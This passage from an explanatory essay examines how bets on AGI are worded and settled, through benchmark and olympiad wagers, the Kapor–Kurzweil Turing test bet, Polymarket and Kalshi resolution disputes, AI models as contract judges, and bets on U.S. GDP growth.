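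Barnett's mistake over MATH was the easiest to avoid. He had assumed the problems were hard because the benchmark's creators described it as difficult and the previous best score was 6.9%. When he finally downloaded the problems, he found that many were simple. He also learned that the low score came from a version of GPT-2, which was already old and small. The flaw in APPS also affects Metaculus's harder list, which uses problems from the same collection.

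One reader who wanted to take the 2030 bet asked for a clause cancelling it if the major laboratories deliberately slowed down. Another asked whether OpenAI's months of checks on GPT-4 before its release would count as a slowdown. The first reader wasn't sure, because OpenAI had built the model quickly and then held it back.

### The olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, gave it more than 16%. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) sets out the terms.

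They staked "epistemic credit" rather than money. If AI won gold, observers who had trusted the two men equally would give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano, or one bit of credit, because he had thought it twice as likely. If AI failed, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had put the chance of failure at 92%, only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. Christiano added that neither had thought very carefully about the question, so observers might reasonably change their opinions less.

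The original terms left the deadline unclear. Yudkowsky had spoken of the ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI built before that summer's olympiad. Christiano later wrote stricter rules, which appear on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The system had to be built before 15 July 2025 and work within the contestants' time limit, and only complete solutions counted. It could try many proofs privately but had to submit one. A company couldn't make 100 attempts and report the best, though 100 companies could make one each. Christiano said he would have given 10% instead of 8% if companies had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year.

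The time limit mattered. Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard in 2024, but they took up to three days on some problems, according to the programmer Simon Willison. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that their systems had reached gold-medal standard within the limit. Christiano confirmed that AI had succeeded, and the market resolved to Yes.

Another Manifold market, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal*, resolved to No because none of the publicly available models came close in an outside evaluation. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* required confirmation from the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge, an AI contest, and from XTX Markets, a trading firm that funds a mathematics prize for AI. A similar cash contract relied on the same contest and prize, and Yes cost a tenth of a cent in its last trades. Traders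 could correctly predict how well AI would do at the mathematics and still lose money because of the sources a contract relied on.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. Epoch AI argues that the result justified a much smaller change. The systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and those five were easy or of medium difficulty by olympiad standards. The sixth was exceptionally hard, so failing to solve it was also weak evidence about the systems' ability. Christiano had partly allowed for this, planning to raise his estimate less if AI won gold without solving the hardest problems.

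### An average of ten abilities

Dan Hendrycks, who led the teams that made MMLU, MATH and APPS, published *A Definition of AGI* with colleagues in 2025. The paper replaces a single exam with an "AGI score" that compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each ability is worth up to 10 points out of 100. The paper gives GPT-4 a score of 27.

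A Manifold market on AGI requires a score of over 95%. Because a system can't earn extra points for being better than human, a failure in one ability can't be made up elsewhere. If nine abilities are at 100% and the tenth is at *s*, the total is

(9 × 100% + *s*) / 10 = 90% + *s*/10

which exceeds 95% only if *s* is above 50%. So a system that scores 50% or less in any of the ten abilities can't win, whatever it does in the others. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the paper, which would have limited it to 90% even with perfect marks elsewhere.

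The threshold still allows odd results. A system that scores 51% in one ability and 100% in the rest averages 95.1% and passes, while a system that scores 94% in all ten fails. Many people would trust the second system with a wider range of work. Someone also has to choose and mark the tests for each ability, so for each of the ten, the market needs the same terms as any other benchmark bet.

### Does a high score amount to AGI?

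ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Ann could argue that Astra's results come close to showing this ability. Astra couldn't have memorised the rules of games it had never seen, and with the Provider Adapter it used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. Sceptics can always propose another test, but if AI keeps passing them, they should eventually have to say what result would change their minds.

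Bob can reply that even the test's makers don't call Astra an AGI. They point out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world. He can also cite Artificial Analysis's first results, in which Astra only equalled its predecessor on the Intelligence Index and did worse on tests of economically valuable tasks and of banking support. Barnett argues more generally that AI has been doing well on benchmarks since 2012, but a huge gap remains between that and reshaping the economy. Losing his bet did change his mind, but by early 2023 his median date for AI radically transforming human life had moved only from about 2070 to 2047.

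Bob has the better argument about any single test, but Ann's gets stronger as AI passes more tests that its developers couldn't have prepared for. A long run of such results should count as evidence even if no single one proves her case. They could bet directly on whether, at the deadline, ARC Prize will still have a test on which ordinary people beat the best AI. Bob would then have to say in advance what would count against him, but a new test published the day before the deadline could win him the bet. They should therefore count only tests that have been open to AI developers for at least a year, and return the stakes if ARC Prize has stopped making tests.

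## Bets that need a judge

Even if Ann and Bob specify a benchmark's version, harness and cost limit, they could find in 2030 that something has happened that their contract doesn't mention. Somebody then has to decide who won. Bettors have given that job to a committee that runs a test, to strangers who vote, and to the exchange that lists the contract.

### A committee that runs a test

Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002). It was the first wager on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's site for bets lasting years. The $20,000 at stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and otherwise to Kurzweil's own foundation.

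*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) gives the rules. A committee of three people picks three judges and three human "foils", who compete with the machine to seem human. Each judge chats by text with each of the four candidates for two hours, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine, and ranks them from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human).

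To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the foils. The ranking guards against judges who call everybody human. If two judges did that but both ranked the machine last, its median rank would be 1, the lowest, and it would fail.

Kurzweil and Kapor each sit on the committee or name someone else, and together they choose a third member with "middle ground" views. If either man is unavailable, the foundation appoints someone to represent the opinions in his original essay, a sensible precaution for a 27-year bet. The rules also provide for a final session in 2029, so the bet shouldn't stall for lack of an organiser, as Metaculus's Turing test might. They define "by 2029" as by the end of that year.

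The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the machine must pass. A machine with a 30% chance of passing each independent trial has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three and a 22% chance of passing at least two. The committee would have to choose between these standards, preferably before anyone sees the results.

In 2014, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman was claimed to have passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, although he stood to gain from accepting the claim. Language models, including GPT-4.5, have since passed tests with much shorter conversations than the wager requires. These results don't settle the wager, because a machine has to pass in a session held under the wager's own rules, with the committee's judges, and meet both parts of the pass rule.

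The length of the interviews matters too. Suppose a judge has a 5% chance of detecting the machine in any five minutes. The machine passes a five-minute chat 95% of the time, but a two-hour interview only 29% of the time (0.95²⁴), and it has about a 21% chance of passing with at least two of three such judges. A long interview also comes closer to testing what the two men were arguing about. Kapor thinks a determined judge would expose a machine by asking about sensations and emotions, which people know from experience and rarely write down. Kurzweil thinks no set of tricks could get a machine through a properly designed test.

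In October 2025, Metaculus users gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, on the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020). Their median date for an AI passing a different "long, informed, adversarial" Turing test was May 2029, which implies a chance not much above 50% before 2030. The tests sound alike, so a bettor should read both sets of rules before treating either figure as the chance of passing a Turing test in general.

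One advantage of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet is that its judges don't have to decide what intelligence is, whereas Marcus and Brundage's panel must judge how general a system is.

### From proposal to vote

Polymarket sends its disputes to a system called UMA, which settles them by a vote among holders of the UMA token. Suppose a trader had decided that Greg Brockman's "I do think we're there" was enough for Yes in the contract on OpenAI. Under the procedure that Polymarket describes, the steps would have been these:

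1. The trader proposes Yes and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. For two hours, anyone can dispute the proposal by posting the same amount. If nobody does, Yes wins, and the trader gets the bond back with a reward.
3. If somebody does, a second round of proposing begins. A second proposal that nobody disputes becomes the result.
4. If somebody disputes the second proposal as well, traders and voters submit evidence for 24 to 48 hours on UMA's channels on Discord, a chat service.
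5. UMA token holders vote, which takes about 48 hours.

A dispute lasts four to six days in total. Anyone who proposes the wrong outcome, or proposes too early, loses the whole $750 bond. This discourages careless proposals in small markets, but that is very little money in a large one. Someone holding 100,000 otherwise worthless Yes shares would gain $100,000 if a Yes proposal succeeded, so proposing Yes is profitable on average if the chance of success is above about 0.75%.

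### Who votes

Votes count in proportion to the tokens a person holds, and most voters are anonymous. A Wall Street Journal analysis in Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes* linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the votes. In more than 300 disputes over a year, or nearly one in five, at least one voter had bet on the result.

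Barron's (2026) found a much higher rate. In a random sample of 50 disputes from a four-month period, 36 had voters with active bets on the outcome, and all of those voters voted in line with their bets. At the Journal's rate, the sample would have contained about ten such disputes. The gap is too wide to be due to chance, so either these conflicts had become more common or the two publications traced accounts differently.

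Voting in line with a bet doesn't prove dishonesty, since someone who sincerely thinks the rules favour No will buy No and vote No. A voter known as Scout, whom the token-pooling group UMA.rocks dismissed from its voting committee in April, told the Journal that voters with no money at stake spent "five minutes max" on research. Even if he is right that they are careless, bettors who study the evidence for hours have a reason to study it selectively, and the losing side can't tell whether they did.

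UMA fines people who vote with the minority, which is supposed to push them towards the correct answer. This works when the facts are plain, because other voters will choose the correct answer too. But if the question is whether a remark counts as an announcement of AGI, a voter who thinks it does but expects most others to disagree can expect to lose money by voting honestly. In one market that Barron's examined, prices seemed to move because a voter with roughly 10% of the vote had announced a Yes on Discord, so those traders were apparently predicting how the vote would go.

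UMA's defenders reply that the complaints come from a few people who lost. A spokesman for the foundation that oversees UMA said it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation, and Polymarket says that only 0.2% of its contracts reach a vote. That low rate offers little reassurance for contracts on AGI, which are much more likely to be disputed than contracts on football scores.

### What does a verb mean?

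The argument over whether Cardi B "performed" at the Super Bowl shows how much can depend on one verb. In ordinary speech a dancer performs, but people who bet on a rapper may reasonably expect her to rap. The $57 million traded on Polymarket and Kalshi covered every possible performer. According to Front Office Sports (2026), more than $5 million of Polymarket's share was on Cardi B, and Kalshi declined to give a figure.

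AGI contracts use verbs that are at least as vague. If a model drafts a legal brief and a lawyer corrects two paragraphs, Ann can argue that the model "does" legal work, and Bob can argue that it only helps. A contract that lists borderline cases and how each one counts would settle some of these arguments in advance. But Kalshi had a rule for one such case, background dancers, and still couldn't establish whether Cardi B sang.

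When a fact stays unknown, the contract needs a fallback. Kalshi settled at its last price for Yes, 26 cents, and cited a rule for ambiguous cases, according to Fortune (2026). Someone who had paid 10 cents for Yes made 16 cents, and someone who had paid 60 lost 34, although nobody had decided whether she performed. For Ann and Bob, returning the stakes would be better than using a price that the last few traders happened to set.

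### Official source or credible reporting?

After Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, the electoral council, which was aligned with President Nicolás Maduro, declared that he had won by about 51% to 44%. GZERO Media's *Who actually won in Venezuela?* reports that the opposition and a number of world leaders rejected the result. The opposition published what it claimed were over 24,000 voting receipts showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won by 30 points.

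Polymarket's contract on the Venezuelan presidential election named official information from the country as its primary source, but also accepted "a consensus of credible reporting". According to Rekt's *Hedging Bets*, Maduro's price rose to 95% after the electoral council announced that he had won, then fell as traders argued over which source took precedence. People had bet about $6 million on the market, which UMA's voters resolved in favor of González.

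*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024) compares this with markets on two other sites. Metaculus had similarly loose wording and resolved its question to Maduro. Manifold avoided the problem because its rule was to pay out on whoever the electoral council declared the winner. That rule might have rewarded a fraud, but bettors could see what they were betting on.

Polymarket's contract on OpenAI relies on the same pair of sources, so Bob could still lose if newspapers report AGI and OpenAI doesn't announce it, even though the company is the "primary" source. He would have a better argument than the people who bet on Maduro did. The Venezuelan council was reporting a count that it might have falsified, but the OpenAI contract is about the announcement itself, which newspapers can't make for the company.

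### Must the event or its disclosure meet the deadline?

Strategy, a company known for hoarding bitcoin, announced on 1 June 2026 that it had sold 32 bitcoins between 26 and 31 May. A Polymarket contract was to pay holders of Yes shares if Strategy sold any bitcoin by 11:59 p.m. on 31 May. The contract was still trading on 1 June, and Galaxy (2026), a report from a crypto firm that held Yes shares, reports that the price of Yes jumped from 10% to about 80%. One trader bought about 700,000 shares at around 76 cents each.

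At 1 p.m. Polymarket posted a note explaining that confirmation after the deadline didn't count. Yes fell below one cent within seconds. Traders disputed two proposals to settle the market as No, and the case went to UMA, where 98.6% of the voting power backed No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The note wiped out bets worth $3.8 million held by 1,838 accounts.

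Galaxy argues that the original rule concerned the sale and didn't require anyone to announce it in time. Experienced traders replied that Polymarket had refused late information in earlier disputes, and that bets might never settle if new facts could always reopen them. Galaxy has an obvious interest in the outcome, but its argument is stronger. Bets have to settle eventually, so some deadline for evidence is justified, and the rules could have allowed a month. That doesn't justify making evidence due at the same minute as the sale, a deadline new traders could learn about only by studying old disputes.

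This problem is likely to arise with AGI because companies test their models privately before releasing them. Suppose a laboratory builds a qualifying system in November 2030 and reveals it in February 2031. Ann wins if the system only had to exist by the deadline, but Bob wins if it also had to be disclosed by then. They can avoid the dispute by requiring the system to exist by 31 December 2030 and accepting evidence that appears within, say, the following six months.

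### Clarifications during trading

Polymarket's note on Strategy was a clarification, an addition to the rules of a contract that people are already trading. Polymarket says a clarification can't change the question's fundamental intent, and that UMA's voters should consider it when they decide. Galaxy says voters have never overturned one. If that is right, Polymarket effectively decided the Strategy question at 1 p.m. on 1 June, and the vote two days later only confirmed it.

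Kalshi settles disputes itself and also issues clarifications. In January 2026, after American forces captured Maduro, it listed a contract on who would "officially lead" Venezuela on 1 June. Most traders backed Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. On 15 April Kalshi explained that if the contract expired that day, it would resolve to Maduro, even though he was in jail in New York, because Venezuelan institutions still recognised him as the constitutional president. The price of Maduro shares then surged, while Rodríguez shares crashed.

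A month earlier, Mint reports, a user called lk6969 had posted about finding "a serious mispricing opportunity" and then pointed out the ambiguity to Kalshi's staff. Kalshi says traders can't profit by reporting problems because they can't predict what it will decide. But they don't need to be confident about the decision, because someone who buys Maduro shares at 10 cents and then asks for a clarification makes money on average if the clarification has more than a 10% chance of favouring Maduro.

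Clarifications do help people who trade afterwards, and leaving a known ambiguity until the last day would probably hurt more people. Exchanges should issue them before much money has changed hands. An exchange that waited until after Brockman's speech to define "official representative" would be choosing which of two groups of customers to favor. In June 2026 the American regulator proposed rules that list "settlement ambiguity" as a possible ground for prohibiting a contract, which would give exchanges a reason to look for ambiguities earlier.

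### Discretion or the literal text

In the Venezuelan cases, UMA's voters used their discretion in 2024 and picked the man who had probably got more votes, so traders who had relied on the word "primary" lost money. Kalshi instead read "officially" strictly in 2026, which rewarded people who had studied the text over those who thought the question was who ran the country.

When strangers trade shares in a bet, the judge should normally follow the literal text. Buyers have never met the drafter and have only the text to go on when they price the shares. If a judge can depart from it, they also have to predict the judge's opinions. Following the text does occasionally produce a silly result. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes a contract on the end of a government shutdown that relied on a federal agency's website. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November, but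 the agency didn't update the site until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost.

Ann can't count on unexpected rulings to cancel out, because she has only one bet on AGI. Even if she had ten, a single argument about whether some model qualifies could decide them all. Some traders think that such risks can go into the price. In the comments on *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, one reader argues that unexpected rulings go either way, so they should mostly cancel out for someone with 10,000 bets. That may be true of a professional trader. Another reader guesses that a third of Metaculus's AI questions, and two-thirds of Manifold's, are ambiguous enough to move his forecast by more than 10%. The benchmark disputes make his guess believable.

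A private bet lasting a decade needs to give its judge more discretion than a tradeable share does. Nobody in 2026 can list every kind of system that might exist in 2036, and by then a literal rule may describe a test that no longer makes sense. Kapor and Kurzweil found a reasonable compromise. They can amend their general rules by agreement, or the committee can if either man is unavailable, but only if the rules prove inconsistent, contrary to Turing's intent, unfair or impossible to carry out. Ann and Bob might leave out "unfair" because it is vague. The other grounds let a judge fix a faulty test without replacing it with a different idea of AGI.

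### AI models as judges

Several people have proposed using a language model as the judge. In a16z crypto's version, whoever creates a contract names the exact model, the instructions it will receive and the sources it may consult, and records all of this on a blockchain before trading starts. At settlement, the model runs once and its answer decides who gets paid. The model holds no shares and nobody can bribe it. It may make mistakes, but traders can study how it tends to answer beforehand, and a16z crypto argues that a judge's predictability matters more than its perfection. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* adds that others must be able to reproduce the model's decisions.

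In early tests, AI judges do well on easy questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a system from Chainlink Labs, a firm that builds oracles, that was 99.7% accurate on sport but only 84–85% on politics and cryptocurrency. UMA's own model is right about 90% of the time, at roughly half a cent per decision. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), the best model agreed with UMA's final ruling in 89.58% of disputes. A model that matched every ruling would also repeat any wrong ones, so this figure doesn't measure accuracy. The models struggled to predict which markets people would dispute, so a drafter can't count on them to find the weak sentence in a contract.

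Using an AI model as the judge is harder when the bet is about AI. If the question is whether OpenAI has built AGI, Bob would have good reason to object to an OpenAI model, because OpenAI has money at stake in the answer. A competitor's model would raise suspicion of the opposite bias. Fixing the model at signing also means that someone must keep it running for years, which favours a model whose files anybody can store and run. Publishing the judge's instructions in advance lets a company test thousands of versions of a press release until the model classifies one as an announcement of AGI.

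If the bet is about ability, the judge may also not be capable enough to settle it. Ann and Bob agree when they sign that AGI hasn't arrived, so both consider any model they fix that day less than generally intelligent. Years later, it would have to assess legal, scientific and engineering work by a far more capable system, possibly accompanied by that system's persuasive explanation. Human judges would face the same problem, but they can run new tests and call in specialists. An old model is better suited to a narrow question, such as whether a company's statement contains one of the four verbs in Kalshi's rule, and even then Ann and Bob should keep a person to hear appeals.

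## Bets that settle on economic statistics

Ann and Bob could also bet on the expected effects of AGI without using the term. If machines could do most paid work, output per person, which government statisticians already measure every quarter, might grow much faster than it does now. Five people made a bet of this kind in August 2026.

### The 2026 growth bet

The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the bet on 14 August on the social network X, where the parties agreed on terms over the next two days. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on very fast growth in the United States, and Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) divides this into three bets. MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, while Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho. The break-even probability is 20%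 in all three.

The bet depends on real GDP per person, which is the value of everything the country produces, adjusted for inflation and divided by the population. The fast-growth side wins if this figure, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, is at least 15% above its previous peak. The previous peak is the highest figure for any quarter at least a year earlier. If *y*(*t*) is the figure for quarter *t*, the fast-growth side needs a quarter *Q* for which

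*y*(*Q*) ≥ 1.15 × the highest *y*(*t*) with *t* ≤ *Q* − 4

U.S. real GDP per capita rose 2.6%, from $65,799 in the last quarter of 2022 to $67,513 in the last quarter of 2023, according to a March 2024 copy of the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real gross domestic product per capita*. Taking $65,799 as the previous peak, the fast-growth side would have needed a 15% rise, to $75,669, over that year.

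News reports usually give American quarterly growth at an annual rate, which is how much the economy would grow if the quarter's pace lasted all year. A headline of "15% growth" for one quarter would mean output had risen by about 3.6%, and the fast-growth side would need four such quarters in a row.

### What each clause prevents

The terms name one data series, A939RX from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), so nobody can later argue for total output or for a different price index. Naming only the agency leaves room for such arguments. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling finds this flaw in another writer's prediction that no Bureau of Labor Statistics "occupational category" will lose half its jobs by 14 February 2029. A tiny sub-category could decide the bet by shrinking from 200,000 jobs to 100,000.

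Even in a named series, the figures can change. BEA currently expresses A939RX in 2017 dollars. If it switched to a later base year and prices had risen 18% in between, every figure in the series would rise by about 18%. The bettors should therefore take the new figure and the previous peak from the same release. The terms imply this but don't state it.

The previous-peak rule excludes a rebound from a recession. Suppose output per person falls from $70,000 to $60,000 and returns to $70,000 a year later. It has risen 16.7%, but people are no richer than before the recession. Under the rule, the fast-growth side would win only if output per person reached $80,500, which is 15% above the previous peak.

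Only humans count toward the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. If statisticians added as many AI systems as there are people, output per head would halve, and the economy would have to grow 130% to get 15% above the old peak. Moll posted the clause on recessions and MacAskill posted the one on humans, so each closed the loophole that could have made him lose. Neither clause covers a disaster that reduces the population. The fast-growth side would win if the population fell by 14% while output stayed the same.

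BEA publishes several estimates for each quarter as more data come in. The first release to show a qualifying quarter settles the bet, but if that release puts the rise between 14.5% and 15.5%, BEA's third estimate decides. Without this rule, Moll and Ho might have to pay because of a first estimate of 15.1% that BEA soon revised to 14.9%.

Later revisions don't reopen a settled bet. Otherwise the winners could never be sure of keeping the money, because statisticians can revise figures years later. This rule can occasionally produce a wrong result. A first estimate of 15.6% would settle the bet even if the third estimate were 14.9%. The opposite error could happen in the last quarter of 2033, when a first estimate of 14.4% would end the bet before BEA could revise it upwards.

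The amounts are in August 2026 dollars and rise with consumer prices, so inflation can't reduce the real value of what the loser owes. If prices rise 3% a year, they will be about 25% higher in early 2034, and MacAskill would owe Moll about $12,500 instead of $10,000.

If BEA abandons the series or the parties dispute the result, a neutral arbiter is supposed to decide the bet, but the parties haven't chosen one. Agreeing on one will be harder once there is a dispute, because each side will want someone likely to favour it. The parties also haven't set any money aside, so the winners will have to trust the losers to pay. Still, this bet comes much closer to passing the clairvoyant test than Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks do, because a clairvoyant with BEA's future releases could name the winner in almost every case.

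### AGI without 15% growth

Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but accepts that the two camps have a "genuine and important disagreement". But they may not disagree about AGI, since growth is only a measurable proxy for it.

Suppose Ann thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2031 and, if it does, a 25% chance of producing 15% growth by the end of 2033. Leaving aside growth without AGI, she puts the chance of fast growth at 15%, so she should join Moll on the sceptical side. Bob gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving but an 80% chance of producing such growth if it does. That puts his chance of fast growth at 24%, so he should join MacAskill, even though he thinks AGI is half as likely as Ann does.

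Sarma and colleagues describe "economic skeptics" who hold views like Ann's. These skeptics mainly doubt that AGI-level abilities would transform the economy quickly, and they expect such a transformation in the 2040s or later.

A survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* suggests how wide this gap could be. It asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI could outperform all software engineers, manage companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and control robots that do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Many people would call that AGI. The median economist expected it to bring annual growth of 3.5% in 2050, and the economists' 80% range was 1% to 7%. AI experts expected 5.3%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*. Growth in a single exceptional year could exceed these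 rates, but the bet requires growth of more than twice the top of the economists' range.

A summary of the same study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), attributes only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts to disagreement about what AI will be able to do. The rest comes from disagreement about how the economy would respond in a given scenario. AI ability probably matters more for 15% growth, which few people expect without extraordinarily capable AI, but a growth bet still tests opinions about economics at least as much as opinions about AI.

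Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, model three paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In the middle one, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030 and the economy grows at twice its normal rate, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Growth reaches 15% a year only in the scenario the researchers call extreme. Even that might not be enough for the fast-growth side to win a bet on 15% growth in output per person, because the researchers' figure is for total GDP. If the population also grew by 0.5%, output per person would rise by only 14.4%.

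Slow adoption is the simplest reason AGI might not produce such growth. Korinek told Michigan Public in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that if "the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it", it won't affect the economy. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson points out in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that electricity took about 30 years to deliver its full benefit, although he expects AI to be much faster.

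Work that AI can't do would also limit growth. If AI took over the tasks of half the workforce at no cost, and every product needed those tasks and the remaining ones in fixed proportions, output would double once everyone had moved to the remaining tasks. It couldn't rise further until those tasks also became more productive. Doubling output per person over ten years takes growth of about 7% a year. Doubling it over five years takes 14.9% a year, so even then Moll and Ho could win by a tenth of a percentage point.

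Regulation could slow growth further. Bryan Caplan, an economist who has made two similar bets, expects regulators to stifle AI as he thinks they have stifled nuclear power. In *Explosive Growth Bet*, he argues that no machine could be persuasive enough to make regulators approve everything at once.

Finally, GDP misses some benefits. Korinek and colleagues note that it largely excludes people's use of AI at home. Trammell, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, thinks statisticians could in principle fix this omission, but he sees a deeper problem in how growth is calculated. Growth in real consumption is an average of the growth in each good, weighted by its share of spending. If AI makes tutoring so cheap that it falls to 0.1% of spending, doubling the amount adds only 0.1 percentage points to measured growth. A new good can even lower the average while making people better off,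 if its quantity grows more slowly than that of other goods. Trammell concludes that robots able to build more robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse.

The best argument on the other side is that AI workers can multiply much faster than people. Matthew Barnett points out, in a passage Caplan quotes, that anyone can copy software cheaply and that factories can make computers faster than parents can raise children. A growing AI workforce could then invent better AI. Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out much of this feedback, as well as rapid progress in robotics, so it may underestimate growth. Barnett's argument is a good reason to expect fast growth eventually, but it is less persuasive for a bet that ends in 2033, because an AGI that appeared in late 2032 would have about a year to raise output per person by 15%.

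### Other thresholds

In 2023 Barnett bet Ted Sanders, and then Caplan, that world output would exceed 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043. Both bets are at 4:1, the same odds as MacAskill's. The bet with Sanders also pays Barnett if the world's energy consumption passes the same threshold, so he could still win if AI transforms production in ways that GDP doesn't measure.

Caplan seems to have misread the terms of his bet with Barnett. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year", but Barnett wins if it rises by more than 30%. "Exceeds 130% of" is easy to confuse with "grows by 130%". Moll's wording, "at least 15% higher than", avoids this problem.

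Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* gives the terms of his bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half of it, in any year through 2044. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Growth of about 7% a year for 20 years would quadruple output, so Karnofsky can win even if employers adopt AI gradually. The lower threshold covers an AI catastrophe, which in Moll's bet would normally count as a win for the sceptics.

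They measure output "conceptually, as opposed to officially", so Caplan would count factories that AI systems were building in space even if no government did. This removes much of the measurement problem, but it requires someone to estimate output that no statistician has measured. Strangers could hardly bet on these terms, because Caplan himself makes the estimate, and Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely "plausible" that output passed a threshold.

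Brynjolfsson's bet with Robert Gordon, another economist, has a much lower threshold. They bet $400 on whether productivity in private nonfarm businesses in the US would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from 2020 to 2029. Growth averaged 1.1% a year in the 2010s, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Brynjolfsson expected AI to push it above 1.8%.

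He is ahead. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports official figures, published on 5 November, that put annual growth since the end of 2019 at 2.2%. He would now win if growth averaged about 1% a year for the rest of the decade, which is below the 1.5% average from 2007 to 2019. In August, the 14 forecasters who had answered Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave him a 66% chance, which now looks low.

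But Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributed little to productivity growth. *The coming productivity growth* (2021) reports that Gordon himself expected a small gain from the pandemic's shift to online work. RAND explains that a temporary surge in investment can also raise productivity without lasting innovation. Productivity rose 2.7% in 2024, yet Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs told Marketplace in March 2025 that AI's effect on the whole economy still looked "quite negligible".

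### When a proxy is good enough

Some people need only a proxy for AGI. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which projects the American government's finances, began to assume that AI will raise productivity, as CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* notes. If productivity grows less than the office assumes, the government will have less money than projected, whether or not AGI has arrived.

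People can test their views on AGI by betting on a proxy if it is much more likely with AGI than without it, and if they roughly agree on both probabilities. Suppose an onlooker gives AGI by 2031 a 50% chance, and thinks 15% growth by the end of 2033 has a 25% chance with AGI and a 1% chance without it. A win for MacAskill's side would then be strong evidence of AGI, raising the onlooker's estimate that it had arrived to 96%. A loss would be only weak evidence against AGI, because it would lower the estimate only to 43%.

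Exceeding a low threshold, by contrast, is weak evidence of AGI. If productivity growth had a 90% chance of exceeding 1.8% with AGI and a 60% chance without it, growth above 1.8% would raise the onlooker's estimate of the probability of AGI from 50% to only 60%, while lower growth would reduce it to 20%.

Ann and Bob could separate the two questions with two bets. The first would be on whether AI can do a list of ordinary professional tasks by the end of 2031. The second would be on whether output per person rises 15% above its previous peak within ten years of AI completing the list, with stakes returned if AI never does. Ann could then win the first bet by being right about AI and the second by being right that growth would be slow.

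## What waiting does to prices and trading

The second of those bets, on growth after AI completes the list, might not settle until the end of 2041. If Ann and Bob each put $100 aside for it now, they give up whatever that money could have earned in 15 years. Traders on an exchange face the same cost, because every pair of Yes and No shares ties up a dollar until the contract settles. The price of "AGI by 2030" can therefore differ from the probability traders assign to it, even if nobody could dispute the wording.

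### The settlement discount

Suppose Ann is certain that an event won't happen within a year, and her savings account pays 4%. A No share would pay her a dollar at the end of the year, but 96 cents in the account would grow to almost as much. She shouldn't pay much more than 96 cents for the share, even though she has no doubt about the outcome.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, express this as a formula:

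price = expected payoff × D

The expected payoff of a share, in dollars, is the chance that it wins. The discount factor D is 1 for a share that pays out immediately and shrinks as the time to settlement grows. If traders want an annual return of *r*, D for a wait of *t* years is 1 / (1 + *r*)ᵗ. The settlement discount is the amount that D takes off the price.

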